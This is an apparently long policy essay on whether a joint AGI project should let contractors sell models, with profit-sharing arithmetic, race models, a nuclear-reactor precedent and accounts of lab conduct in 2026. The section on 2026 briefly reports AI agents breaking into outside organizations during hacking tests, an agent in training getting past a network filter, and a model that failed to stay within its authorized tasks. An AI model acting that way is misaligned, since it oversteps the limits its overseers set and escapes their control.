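MacAskill reserves 10% of equity for countries in good standing, which would split half of it equally and half by population. Suppose the project makes $200 billion a year in profit, pays all of it out, and has 150 eligible countries. These numbers are invented, and the profit is generous given the labs' current losses.

Each half of the reserved equity would then earn $10 billion. A country with 1% of the eligible population would receive $66.7 million from the half split equally among 150 countries and $100 million from the half split by population, or about $167 million in total.

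| Share of eligible population | From the equal half | From the population half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $66.7m | $1m | $67.7m |
| 1% | $66.7m | $100m | $166.7m |
| 20% | $66.7m | $2,000m | $2,066.7m |

The half that is split equally strongly favours small countries, whose budgets it could noticeably increase. All 150 together would get $20 billion, while the United States would receive $104 billion for its 52% share.

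These payments would probably not stop a country that was able to race. Few countries with 1% of the eligible population could pay for a frontier training run, even at Belfield's estimates, and a larger country that could pay for one might not give up its ambitions for $2 billion a year. The payments might do more to discourage theft, which is far cheaper than training. Under the draft, a country that carries out cyberattacks on members loses its good standing and therefore its payment.

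Commercialization rights would also shrink the pool. If contractors kept half of the $200 billion as profit, the payment to the 1% country would fall to $83 million. Its people might still be better off if competition between the contractors made AI cheap enough.

### What has happened to prices

Unlike a single official supplier, competing sellers have to keep prices close to costs. They also look for customers whom the supplier might neglect, such as speakers of a small language or hospitals with unusual record systems. In the simplest textbook model, with a straight-line demand curve, a monopolist passes on only half of any fall in its unit cost, while fully competitive sellers pass on all of it.

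AI prices have fallen very fast while several labs have competed. The research group Epoch AI reported in March 2025 that the price per token (a word or fragment of a word) for a fixed level of performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50. Epoch warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last. It also left out reasoning models, because they write out long workings before they answer and so cost more to use than their token prices suggest.

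Customers care about the price of a finished task. If the price per token halves but a new model uses six times as many tokens, each task costs three times as much. But per-task prices can also fall quickly. ARC Prize, which runs a test of abstract puzzles, estimated that an OpenAI model that scored 88% in late 2024 cost about $4,500 per task. A year later, another OpenAI model scored 90.5% at $11.64 per task. Customers' bills tend to rise when they switch to the newest model and give it harder work, even as last year's abilities become cheap. Poor countries could therefore benefit greatly from falling prices and still be unable to afford much use of the most advanced models.

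It is unclear how much of the fall in prices was due to competition. Better chips and more efficient models would reduce a monopolist's costs too. But labs have also lowered prices by training new models that matched a rival's for less, and a joint project with a ban on outside training would end that competition.

### Several sellers, one model

The project might keep some of the benefit of competition by letting several contractors sell products built on one shared model. If they only resold API access, they could compete on price, customer support and privacy without training anything. This would lower their resale margins but not the project's own charge. Suppose the project charges $8 for a unit of use and a single reseller charges $14. Three resellers might bring the price down to $9, but they could not stay in business charging less than $8. For the price to fall further, the project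 would have to cut its own charge, which would reduce the profits it shares with other countries.

Contractors would not be satisfied with this for long. Competition between sellers of an identical product removes most of their profit, so a non-exclusive right to resell the model would be a poor substitute for the revenue labs would give up by joining. The labs would have good reason to ask for permission to fine-tune the model, or for access to the next one before their competitors.

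Fine-tuning would make the products more varied, but it could also restart the race to build more capable models. Training after the initial run can greatly improve a model's ability to write software or carry out long tasks. A shared model would save each contractor the cost of the largest training run, and contractors could spend that money competing on this later training. Rules that separated harmless adaptation from frontier development would have to depend on what the tuned model could do, because a lab can use much the same methods to improve a bookkeeping assistant and a model that does AI research.

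## How would the right to sell keep labs racing?

A lab that releases a clearly better model can sign up customers before its competitors have anything comparable. Revenue from those customers pays for chips and staff that help the lab build the next model first. In the third quarter of 2026, sales covered about 97% of Anthropic's operating costs and 48% of OpenAI's. Computing makes up most of AI companies' expenses, according to an Epoch AI analysis cited in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). A lab that falls behind loses some sales and so has less to spend on catching up.

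Early customers can help a lab keep its lead. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, point out that users' prompts and corrections are useful training data, and that a company whose AI agents have learned its habits will find it hard to switch to another lab's. They add that a lab with the best internal model can use it to write code for the next one, an advantage that doesn't depend on having customers. A contractor could gain that advantage by using the project's model in its own research, even without the right to sell models.

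A ban on training outside the project would interrupt this cycle, because a contractor could not spend its sales revenue on its own frontier model. It could still spend it on improving products built on the project's model.

### A contest for $40 billion

A simple economic model, the Tullock contest, relates the labs' spending to the contested prize. Two labs spend x₁ and x₂ on getting ahead, and lab 1 wins the prize V with probability x₁/(x₁ + x₂). If it spends twice as much as lab 2, it wins two times in three. Neither lab gets its money back, whether it wins or loses, so lab 1's expected profit is V · x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − x₁.

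Lab 1 keeps spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when V · x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1. Two identical labs spend the same amount x, so the condition becomes V/(4x) = 1, and each spends V/4. If the contested prize V is $40 billion, each lab spends $10 billion. Each has a 50% chance of winning, which is worth $20 billion, so its expected profit is $10 billion.

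Both labs would do better if both spent less. At $5 billion each, they would still have even chances and each expect a profit of $15 billion. But if lab 2 kept to $5 billion, lab 1 could raise its own expected profit to $16.7 billion by spending about $9.1 billion. Lab 2 would have the same incentive, so an informal promise to slow down would be hard to keep.

With n identical labs, each spends V(n − 1)/n².

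| Labs | Each spends | All spend | Each lab's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $0 | $40bn |
| 2 | $10bn | $20bn | $10bn |
| 3 | $8.9bn | $26.7bn | $4.4bn |
| 4 | $7.5bn | $30bn | $2.5bn |

As more labs join, each spends less because its chance of winning falls, but total spending approaches the full value of the prize. Expected profits also fall quickly, which should limit how many labs enter. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) uses a different contest model and reaches a similar conclusion, that only the most competitive teams would take part in a winner-takes-all race, so there would probably never be many of them.

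If the project also pays each of two contractors a $5 billion fee, win or lose, each one's expected profit rises to $15 billion. An extra dollar spent on speed brings the same return as before, so each still spends $10 billion. If only the winner received the fee, the contested prize would be $45 billion and each would spend $11.25 billion. Only income that depends on being ahead adds to the race, which is why later proposals to pool profits or delay sales are relevant.

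The result assumes that labs can borrow whatever they want to spend. A lab that is short of cash might use a guaranteed fee to race harder, as long as there was a prize to win. The model also assumes that a lab's chance of winning depends fairly closely on its spending. If luck mattered more, so that the odds depended on the square roots of x₁ and x₂, each lab would spend half as much.

### When labs cut safety

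A lab can spend more on speed without becoming careless, since it could hire more researchers and cut no tests. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams gain speed by giving up safety. Each of n teams has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

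A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The e stands for "enmity", which can be a commercial loss as well as hatred. A lab that would earn $100 billion if it succeeded first and $60 billion if a rival did has an enmity of 0.4. A contractor that would receive the same fee either way has an enmity close to zero.

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's skill, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, so se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is more than 1, they choose full safety.

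When µ = 1, dropping all precautions is worth as much as the largest possible difference in skill. Two teams with an enmity of 1 choose s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%, and with four teams it is 75%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose full safety, but four teams still run a 50% risk. A modest contested prize could therefore be tolerable with two contractors but dangerous with four. This assumes that in a disaster each team loses everything it hoped to gain. A company that expected others to bear most of the damage would start cutting safety for a smaller prize.

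Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman suggest merging teams into joint projects to reduce enmity. Letting the contractors in such a project sell competing products would bring some of that enmity back.

In another version of the model, each team knows its own skill but not its rivals', and the less skilled teams take more risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also found that trailing encourages risk-taking. In the experiment, people chose between safe and unsafe development in a two-player race, under three levels of maximum risk. The players had far less at stake than a lab does, so the experiment is better evidence about the direction of the effect than about its size.

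### Newer models of the race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) separates two reasons for labs to hurry. Each lab wants the commercial prize, and each considers only part of the danger its speed creates, because a catastrophe would destroy its rivals' businesses as well as its own. His model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

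| Three labs in Gan's model | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| They race for the prize | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed does not affect the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets their research spending | 69 months | 6% |

In this scenario, removing the contest for the prize achieves most of what a common rule would, but its share of the total risk reduction depends on the order of the steps. If Gan first makes each lab count all the danger from its own research, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. Its average share over both orders is 65%. That average falls to 44% when he starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead.

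These figures cannot show that commercial prizes cause real labs to race. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's illustrative scenario, assumed how much computing racing labs devote to research, and chose the strength of the contest to fit these assumptions. His model does show that the prize would have to matter a great deal if labs behaved that way.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competitors make matters worse, because dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety towards speed. If there are enough firms, they race even though each expects AGI's arrival to leave it worse off. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a firm that stays out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

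Rivalry does not always lead to a race, however. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. The danger grows as the leading firm's capabilities move further ahead of safety research, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, a strategy in which the leader pauses for safety to catch up is stable and racing is not. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Two contractors with products to sell might therefore hold back without being told to, if both believed the danger was serious.

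Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint becomes harder if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and his co-authors seem to find the opposite. In their example with two teams, µ = 1 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when each team knows both teams' skill. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can use information only to judge how much risk they need to take to win, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to detect cheating and respond to it. A joint project should therefore be more willing to share progress reports between contractors if it can also slow down whoever breaks the rules.

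### One or several contractors, with or without a ban

Whether a right to sell keeps labs racing depends mainly on how many labs may sell and whether anyone may train frontier models outside the project. The table applies the contest model to four arrangements that all include a right to sell. It assumes two outside labs if there is no ban on outside training, and a $40 billion prize for the best frontier model. With a ban, it assumes two contractors compete for $12 billion from products built on a shared model and $8 billion from the next contract. All these sums are invented.

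| Arrangement | What labs race for | Labs in the race | Total spending on the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| One contractor, with a ban | Nothing while the contract lasts | 1 | $0 |
| Two contractors, with a ban | Better products on the shared model, and the next contract | 2 | $10bn |
| One contractor, no ban | The next frontier model | 3 | $26.7bn |
| Two contractors, no ban | The next frontier model | 4 | $30bn |

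The last two rows leave out smaller contests over contracts and adapted products. They also show why refusing commercialization rights would achieve little in a project without a ban, because the contractors would stay in the same race with one fewer product. With a ban, the members could decide how much commercial competition to allow.

A single contractor under a ban would still prefer to sell sooner. At Gan's assumed interest rate of 0.25% a month, waiting a month for a $40 billion profit costs about $100 million. That is a small incentive compared with the fear of losing the whole market to a rival. Having only one contractor would be a much bigger drawback for the members when the contract came up for renewal, because no other lab with recent frontier experience could replace it.

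The ban would also make the first contract more valuable. If losing bidders had to leave frontier development, labs would have good reason to hurry before the project began, because a better model might persuade the members to choose them. Two bidders competing for a contract worth $40 billion in profit would each spend $10 billion on that earlier race. The members could reduce this racing by judging bids more on safety records and security than on the latest test scores.

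With two contractors and a ban, the race moves to products built on the shared model. Sharing more than the model might slow that race. In Gan's calculations, labs that publish every capability finding immediately slow to the pace a common rule would set, because none can get ahead and each takes into account all the danger its research adds. But a contractor with its own product to sell would have a reason to keep its best tuning methods private, and the contractors would keep racing to improve those methods.

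A shared model could also affect when contractors release their products. Choi and colleagues study two firms that can release a risky product now or test it first. The first to release gets a larger market share. When the two technologies are alike, they are more likely to be both safe or both unsafe. If both are safe, the firms will end up competing, which makes an early market share more valuable and a premature release more likely. But if private testing reveals little, each firm may prefer to let the other release first and learn from its mistakes. Two contractors with the same base model could therefore be quicker to release if their safety tests are good than if they are poor.

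How far a product race could go depends on what the ban covers. If the threshold of 10^27 operations in Forethought's draft applied only to the training a contractor added to the project's model, a lab could do a great deal of further training without breaking the rule. That many operations would take almost 700 million chip-hours on H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed, which would cost about $1.4 billion per model at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Competition on that scale might produce new frontier capabilities, so a ban based only on the amount of computing would have to count the shared model's training as well.

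Even without a ban, the project's larger training runs might discourage some of the outside labs. Suppose there is one contractor and one outside lab, and each dollar the contractor spends counts for as much as four of its rival's. Each would then spend $6.4 billion instead of $10 billion, and the contractor would win 80% of the time. The project might also slow the others by setting an example. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when a firm credibly commits to caution, its rivals slow down too, and that a cautious public project can help in some circumstances. Gan expects less from one lab's restraint. In his model of three labs, when one almost stops its research, the others cut theirs from 50% of their computing to 35%, which achieves about a quarter of the risk reduction from a common rule. The project's promise of caution would also be harder to believe if its contractor earned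 more by arriving first.

### Would rivalry with China get worse?

Hadshar and Davidson doubt that merging Western AGI projects would reduce racing overall (*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Forethought, 2024). They expect a merger to reduce rivalry among Western developers, but perhaps not by much, since teams inside the project could still compete and regulation could reduce racing between separate companies even without a merger. The effect on racing with China is less clear. Pooling Western chips might give the United States a larger lead and more room to pause. But China might pool its own resources in response, and bureaucracy and reduced innovation might slow the Western project.

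The contest model partly supports the idea that a large lead makes a race less intense. If the two labs in the earlier example were countries, a fourfold advantage would reduce each side's spending from $10 billion to $6.4 billion. If China caught up by centralizing too, each would spend $10 billion again. Hadshar and Davidson also worry that a project founded to beat China would find it politically hard to slow down, even with a comfortable lead. Their best guess is that centralization would intensify the race with China and do more harm than good, mainly because it concentrates power. They call their note rough and both conclusions very uncertain.

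Hadshar and Davidson are more favourable to commercial rights. One design they suggest would limit the central project to initial training and safety tests, and require it to share nearly state-of-the-art models with several companies, which would fine-tune them and sell access. This would give more people access to AI and leave the project with less power. It resembles the arrangement with two contractors and a ban, so it would probably allow a race over products. They think such competition can also improve safety, because companies examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible and sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference. Customer pressure is likely to be weakest for the gravest risks, because customers can more easily judge whether a model writes working code than whether it would help someone build a weapon.

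Frazier (2026), in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, wants labs to keep competing at the frontier itself. He compares AI with the American car industry under Ford, General Motors and Chrysler, when buyers had few choices and innovation followed similar paths. This is a fair warning about relying on a single contractor. But a lack of innovation in cars doesn't endanger people who never buy one, whereas models of the AI race deal with accidents that would harm everyone.

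### Are labs racing, and is it for money?

Some authors deny that there is a race to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, say that an actor is racing if its AI development is driven mainly by the goal of reaching AGI before others. They argued that this was not happening, since governments invested relatively little in frontier systems, staff still moved between leading labs and countries, and developers published the weights of many frontier models. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, also argue that the United States and China are not in a race, and that one would not be worth running.

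These objections mostly concern states. Companies can compete for customers while their governments do little, and researchers who change employers may even help rivals keep up. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes a "furious race" among the labs and blames it on commercial pressure to beat competitors and gain market share. Fudenberg and Koh recount that by September 2026 the heads of several labs, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had publicly supported slowing frontier development. That suggests they felt some pressure to go faster than they wanted, although their companies' conduct is better evidence than their statements.

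Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country gains little by racing alone, because speed brings serious risks and a lead may not bring lasting dominance. On their account, racing makes sense only for a country that expects its rival to race, so talk of a race can start one. The project's commercial sales could also start a race if a rival state saw them as a bid for dominance, even if the contractors only wanted the money.

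Labs may also want to win for reasons that a ban on sales would not remove. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both said a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states. A lab's leaders might similarly distrust a domestic competitor with powerful AI. If each of two labs would give up $20 billion to stop the other from winning, on top of the $40 billion in contested profit, each would spend $15 billion on the race. Without commercial rights, each would still spend $5 billion.

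## Have contractors and AI labs raced when they had products to sell?

Westinghouse and General Electric learned to build nuclear reactors on US government programmes and then competed to sell them to electric utilities. They are a useful precedent for contractor labs because their prices, orders and estimated losses are on record, whereas models of the AI race rely on assumed numbers.

Both companies came to reactors largely through military work. Johnston (2011) lists them among the firms that entered the field through projects to build nuclear-powered submarines and aircraft, and General Electric also ran the plutonium plants at Hanford. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private reactors, gave companies access to restricted data, let them patent civilian nuclear technology and put the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge of licensing.

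The public had paid for much of the research behind the two firms' products. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a history of US reactors written for the Department of Energy, traces both companies' reactor types to early AEC experiments. The AEC also subsidized demonstration plants so that utilities and manufacturers could gain experience. A joint project that let its contractors sell models would divide the work in much the same way, with the public funding research and companies selling the products.

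The right to sell did not start a race by itself. Nine years passed between the Act and the first order for a full-size plant without public money. Small reactors produced expensive electricity, and utilities did not want to pay for large ones that nobody had built. Both manufacturers also feared accidents and told Congress that they would not sell commercial reactors without protection from liability. In 1957 Congress capped what a plant's owner would have to pay, which shifted some of the damage to the public so that a market could begin. In the race model of Armstrong and his co-authors, a smaller prize is enough to make a developer cut safety if it expects others to bear most of the damage.

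### Thirteen plants at a fixed price

*Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978) describes how reactor sales finally took off. Around the start of 1963, Westinghouse won orders for two subsidized reactors at about $180 per kilowatt of capacity after the subsidy, while coal plants cost $110 to $160. In December 1963, General Electric agreed to build a plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for $132 per kilowatt without a subsidy. Nuclear fuel was cheaper than coal, so at that price the reactor would produce cheaper electricity than a coal plant on the same site.

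Oyster Creek was a "turnkey" plant. The manufacturer designed it, built it and got it through licensing for a fixed price, and the utility took over once it worked. Montgomery and Quirk count 13 turnkey orders before General Electric withdrew the offer in June 1966 and Westinghouse effectively did the same. Gillespie and colleagues count 14, because they include a contract that capped the price instead of fixing it.

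| | Turnkey plants | Cost reported by utilities | Estimated cost to the builder | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Electric | 7 | $773m | $1,381m | $608m |
| Westinghouse | 6 | $478m | $949m | $471m |
| Together | 13 | $1,251m | $2,330m | $1,079m |

On these figures, the two companies recovered about 54 cents of every dollar they spent. Montgomery and Quirk call the loss estimates "at best, educated guesses", though executives at the two companies also suggested in letters that losses totaled around $1 billion.

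It is less clear how much the companies meant to lose. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* describes the contracts as loss leaders, and says General Electric accepted overruns so it could take the lead if demand grew. Montgomery and Quirk are sceptical, pointing out that annual increases in labour costs jumped from about 5% to 30% starting in 1967, after the companies had stopped offering fixed prices. They think the manufacturers were paying for demonstration plants because they would profit most if large reactors proved workable. On either account, the companies were willing to subsidize sales to win a market, as the contest model would predict, but they had probably planned to spend far less than $1.1 billion.

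The contest favoured firms that could afford losses. According to Gillespie and colleagues, the number of potential suppliers fell from 14 to four, and two of those four still account for about 80% of US nuclear capacity. Cowan (1990) argues in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that the Navy's early choice of water-cooled reactors helped that design dominate the civilian market, although another might have been better. If a joint project's first contractor built a large business on one training method, it might be similarly hard for the project to switch to another.

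### Larger reactors, untested cooling

Oyster Creek was a 650-megawatt plant, while the largest US power reactor in commercial service in 1963 produced 265 megawatts. By the mid-1970s, the typical order was for 1,000 megawatts or more. Manufacturers and utilities expected larger units to cost less per kilowatt, which would help them compete with coal.

Utilities ordered plants before they could find out whether this was true. Gillespie and colleagues report that by the time the first full-size commercial plants came into service in 1968 and 1969, utilities had ordered 70 gigawatts of new capacity, about 70 times what was installed at the end of 1967. In the year and a half after the turnkey offers ended, utilities ordered another 44 plants on contracts that made them pay for any overruns. They knew what General Electric and Westinghouse had charged for the turnkey plants, but not what those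 plants would cost to build.

They badly underestimated costs. For reactors ordered in 1966 without a fixed price, the average estimate rose from $122 per kilowatt in January 1967 to $429 in April 1976, far more than general inflation would explain. In a history of the industry quoted by the Texas Observer (1979), Bupp and Derian found that cost estimates were no more accurate for reactors ordered in the early 1970s than for much earlier ones.

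Reactor size was part of the problem. Gillespie and colleagues reproduce a statistical analysis in which the US Energy Information Administration separately estimated the effects of size and construction time on cost. With construction time held constant, doubling a reactor's size reduced its cost per kilowatt by about a third. But a reactor twice the size also took about 66% longer to build. Once that delay is included, doubling the size raised the cost per kilowatt by about 25%. These figures are rough because the analysis left out at least 26 unfinished plants, some of them among the slowest to build.

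The rush of orders also overloaded the regulator, as Montgomery and Quirk's figures show.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Average wait for a construction permit, by year of application |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 7 | 7.5 months |
| 1966 | 21 | 11.9 months |
| 1967 | 31 | 13.5 months |
| 1968 | 16 | 27.2 months |
| 1969 | 8 | 23.5 months |
| 1970 | 15 | 38.4 months |

Opponents of nuclear power held up some of these applications, but Montgomery and Quirk blame much of the early delay on the limited capacity of the AEC's staff and safety advisers. Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992), a history sponsored by the agency that took over the AEC's regulatory role, also describes the boom as unanticipated and its effect on regulation as enormous. A joint project's safety testers could also lack capacity if several contractors submitted products at once.

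Larger reactors also had a new safety problem. Fuel keeps giving off heat after a reactor shuts down, and a large core gives off more. If a pipe broke and the core lost its cooling water, the fuel could melt, and by 1966 the AEC's advisers doubted that the building around a large reactor would contain the melted fuel. Safety therefore depended on emergency systems that would flood the core with water, and nobody had tested these systems at full size.

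In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, much of the emergency water escaped before it could cool the core. The industry objected that the model was too small to represent a real reactor. The AEC held hearings, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes as controversial, from January 1972 into 1973, and tightened its rules at the end of 1973. By then utilities had ordered almost 200 reactors in 11 years. Larger tests from 1978 were more reassuring, so the emergency systems may have been adequate all along, but the manufacturers had sold the reactors a decade before they had this evidence.

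### How far the reactor contest resembles AI

The reactor contest supports part of the case against commercialization rights. Two contractors that had built their skills with public money sold reactors below cost to win customers, and in the resulting boom, customers ordered plants before there was enough evidence on cost and safety. The contest does not show that the contractors knowingly sold unsafe plants, or that their rivalry caused an accident. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 happened in a reactor made by Babcock & Wilcox, which had won its commercial orders after the turnkey period.

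Rivalry between the two companies was only one reason for the rush. They also had to compete with coal, and demand for electricity was growing by around 7% a year. The federal government promoted reactors to provide cheap power and keep the United States technologically competitive. France later built dozens of large reactors quickly with one state utility and, from 1975, one reactor manufacturer. So a joint project with one contractor could still expand too fast if its members were impatient.

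Buyers can discover a mistake sooner with AI models than with reactors. The plants ordered just after the turnkey period took six to eight years to enter service, and utilities bought many more in the meantime. An AI customer can try a model on the day of its release and switch to another the next month. This faster feedback should prevent some of the utilities' errors, but it would come too late for a danger that appears during training or in the lab's own use of the model.

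A reactor also needed AEC permission before construction and again before operation. US law requires no equivalent licence for training and releasing a frontier model, though a joint project could require one in its contracts. The AEC was responsible for both licensing reactors and promoting nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, which suggests that whoever issues the project's licences should not also promote sales.

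General Electric and Westinghouse had less to lose than the AI labs do. According to the LWR Study Group's *ERDA's Role in the Development and Acceptance of Light Water Reactors* (1977), a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, no main reactor manufacturer was known to have more than 10% of its business in reactors. Most of these manufacturers could easily have made parts for coal plants instead. An AI model can also help design the next one, which a reactor could not do. Both differences should make it harder for an AI lab to accept second place.

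### What the labs did in 2026

The clearest sign of competitive pressure on a frontier lab is Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The change came in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

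Anthropic, which presents itself as cautious, had therefore made its caution depend on how close its rivals were. It may have done this because it was worried about losing sales, or because it thought that stopping would leave less careful developers at the frontier. In either case, a joint project should not rely on a contractor's voluntary promise to stop, because the contractor can withdraw it when competition gets closer.

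The leading labs are close. In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) describe OpenAI, Anthropic and Google releasing models within weeks or even days of each other. The testing company Artificial Analysis had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied at the top of its index in early September 2026. By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead. In the contest model, evenly matched labs spend more than labs with a clear leader among them. But the lead could change just as often if each lab released models on its own schedule and ignored the others, so these changes are only weak evidence of a race.

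Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, is a better measure of the pace of development. The highest score on the index rose by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026. OpenAI's annualized revenue grew from $6 billion in 2024 to $50 billion in October 2026, so much larger commercial rewards did not visibly speed up progress. The rewards may still have mattered, since labs might have needed much more money just to keep the same pace.

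AI labs have sometimes slowed down despite having products to sell. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then paused, for two weeks, some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

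OpenAI stopped again in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause all other training of its most capable models, all testing of them, and any use of them with tools. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized tasks.

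Anthropic's pauses were narrower. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused the riskier kinds of training for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests. It released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after announcing the pauses. It had taken a more commercially costly step in April, when it withheld Mythos from the public because the model was so good at finding security flaws, though selected customers could still use it.

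Labs can therefore hold back products they could sell. OpenAI shelved a release in the same month that Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, giving up a chance to respond to its closest rival. But OpenAI's pauses came after its agents had misbehaved, so they are weak evidence about whether it would stop in response to a warning alone. OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to shelve the release, since a model that exceeds its instructions could drive away business customers and bring lawsuits.

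A pause in training also costs less at first than a pause in sales, because customers keep paying for models already on the market. The valuation OpenAI reportedly sought fell from about $1.4 trillion in late September to $1.25 trillion in November. Investors may have been reacting to its pauses, but the correction to its revenue figure came between those dates, so it is hard to tell.

Both companies also called for a slower industry. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators working inside the labs, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that frontier development needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would do the same.

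Neither promised to slow down alone, as one would expect if each feared losing ground by going first. But a company that doubts any agreement will happen also risks little by calling for coordination. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, even though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. The voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September covered internal controls and outside auditors.

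### Motives other than revenue

OpenAI was trying to build AGI before it had much to sell. Gertz and Kilcrease quote Altman saying in 2019 that the company had "no current plans to make revenue". He expected to build a generally intelligent system first and then ask it how to earn a return for investors. OpenAI already hoped to profit, since it had promised investors a return, but current sales could not have driven the work.

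The Chinese lab DeepSeek is another example. It began as a side project of a trading firm that used AI to pick investments, and it came close to the leading American labs while giving its model weights away. A developer can join the race for reputation or national standing, or to use the technology in another business. Gertz and Kilcrease also note that OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, a legal form for companies with missions beyond profit, and they would still have those missions if sales were banned.

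Rivalry with China makes it even harder to isolate the effect of revenue. Gertz and Kilcrease write that the wish to stay ahead of strategic competitors could lead developers to neglect the risks of misuse and loss of control, and that a pause in the United States could weaken its position against countries that don't pause. A lab that cites this rivalry as its reason for moving fast may believe it, but the argument is also convenient for a company that wants to keep selling.

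These motives also reinforce one another. A lab that wants to reach AGI first for reasons of principle needs customers to pay for its chips, and talking about AGI can help a lab that mainly wants customers attract researchers. The evidence from 2026 is consistent with commercial pressure, but it can't show how much of the racing would stop if labs lost the right to sell, because nobody has observed the same lab with and without that right.

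### How the market could change the incentives

Gertz and Kilcrease consider what would happen if AI became a monopoly, stayed with a few rivals or became a commodity supplied by many firms. A single firm might find it easier to let safety research keep pace with new abilities, but society would depend on the firm so heavily that a government could struggle to regulate it. With a few rivals, much would depend on whether they could avoid cutting corners to keep up with one another. Governments would have a manageable number of companies to coordinate, and might let them agree on safety practices without treating it as collusion.

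If low-priced competitors could quickly copy each advance, the leading labs would have less reason to pay for the next one. Gertz and Kilcrease suggest that most customers might settle for models with roughly 80% of frontier performance at 10% of the price. Labs would then earn less from being first, which might slow the race at the frontier. But companies in such a crowded market would be less willing to pay for safety. Gertz and Kilcrease cite reports that safeguards take up 5% to 16% of the computing needed to run leading models.

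Suppose two companies each charge $100 for the same amount of use. One has many competitors and spends $90 on computing, leaving a profit of $10. The other has few competitors and spends $40, leaving $60. Removing the safeguards would save the first company $4.50 to $14.40, raising its profit by 45% to 144%, while the second company's profit would rise by only 3% to 11%. If contractors ran their own versions of a shared model and competed mainly on price, they would be in the first company's position. The project could avoid this by running the safeguards itself and including their cost in what it charged every contractor.

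The type of customer also matters. Gertz and Kilcrease expect large businesses and governments to want reliable, well-understood systems, which could reward labs for being careful. Consumers are less likely to pay for protection against dangers that mostly fall on other people. Even cautious businesses may struggle to choose well, because labs publish safety information in different formats and mainly for technical readers. A project that required its contractors to report results from the same tests in the same format would help buyers compare products on safety as well as ability.

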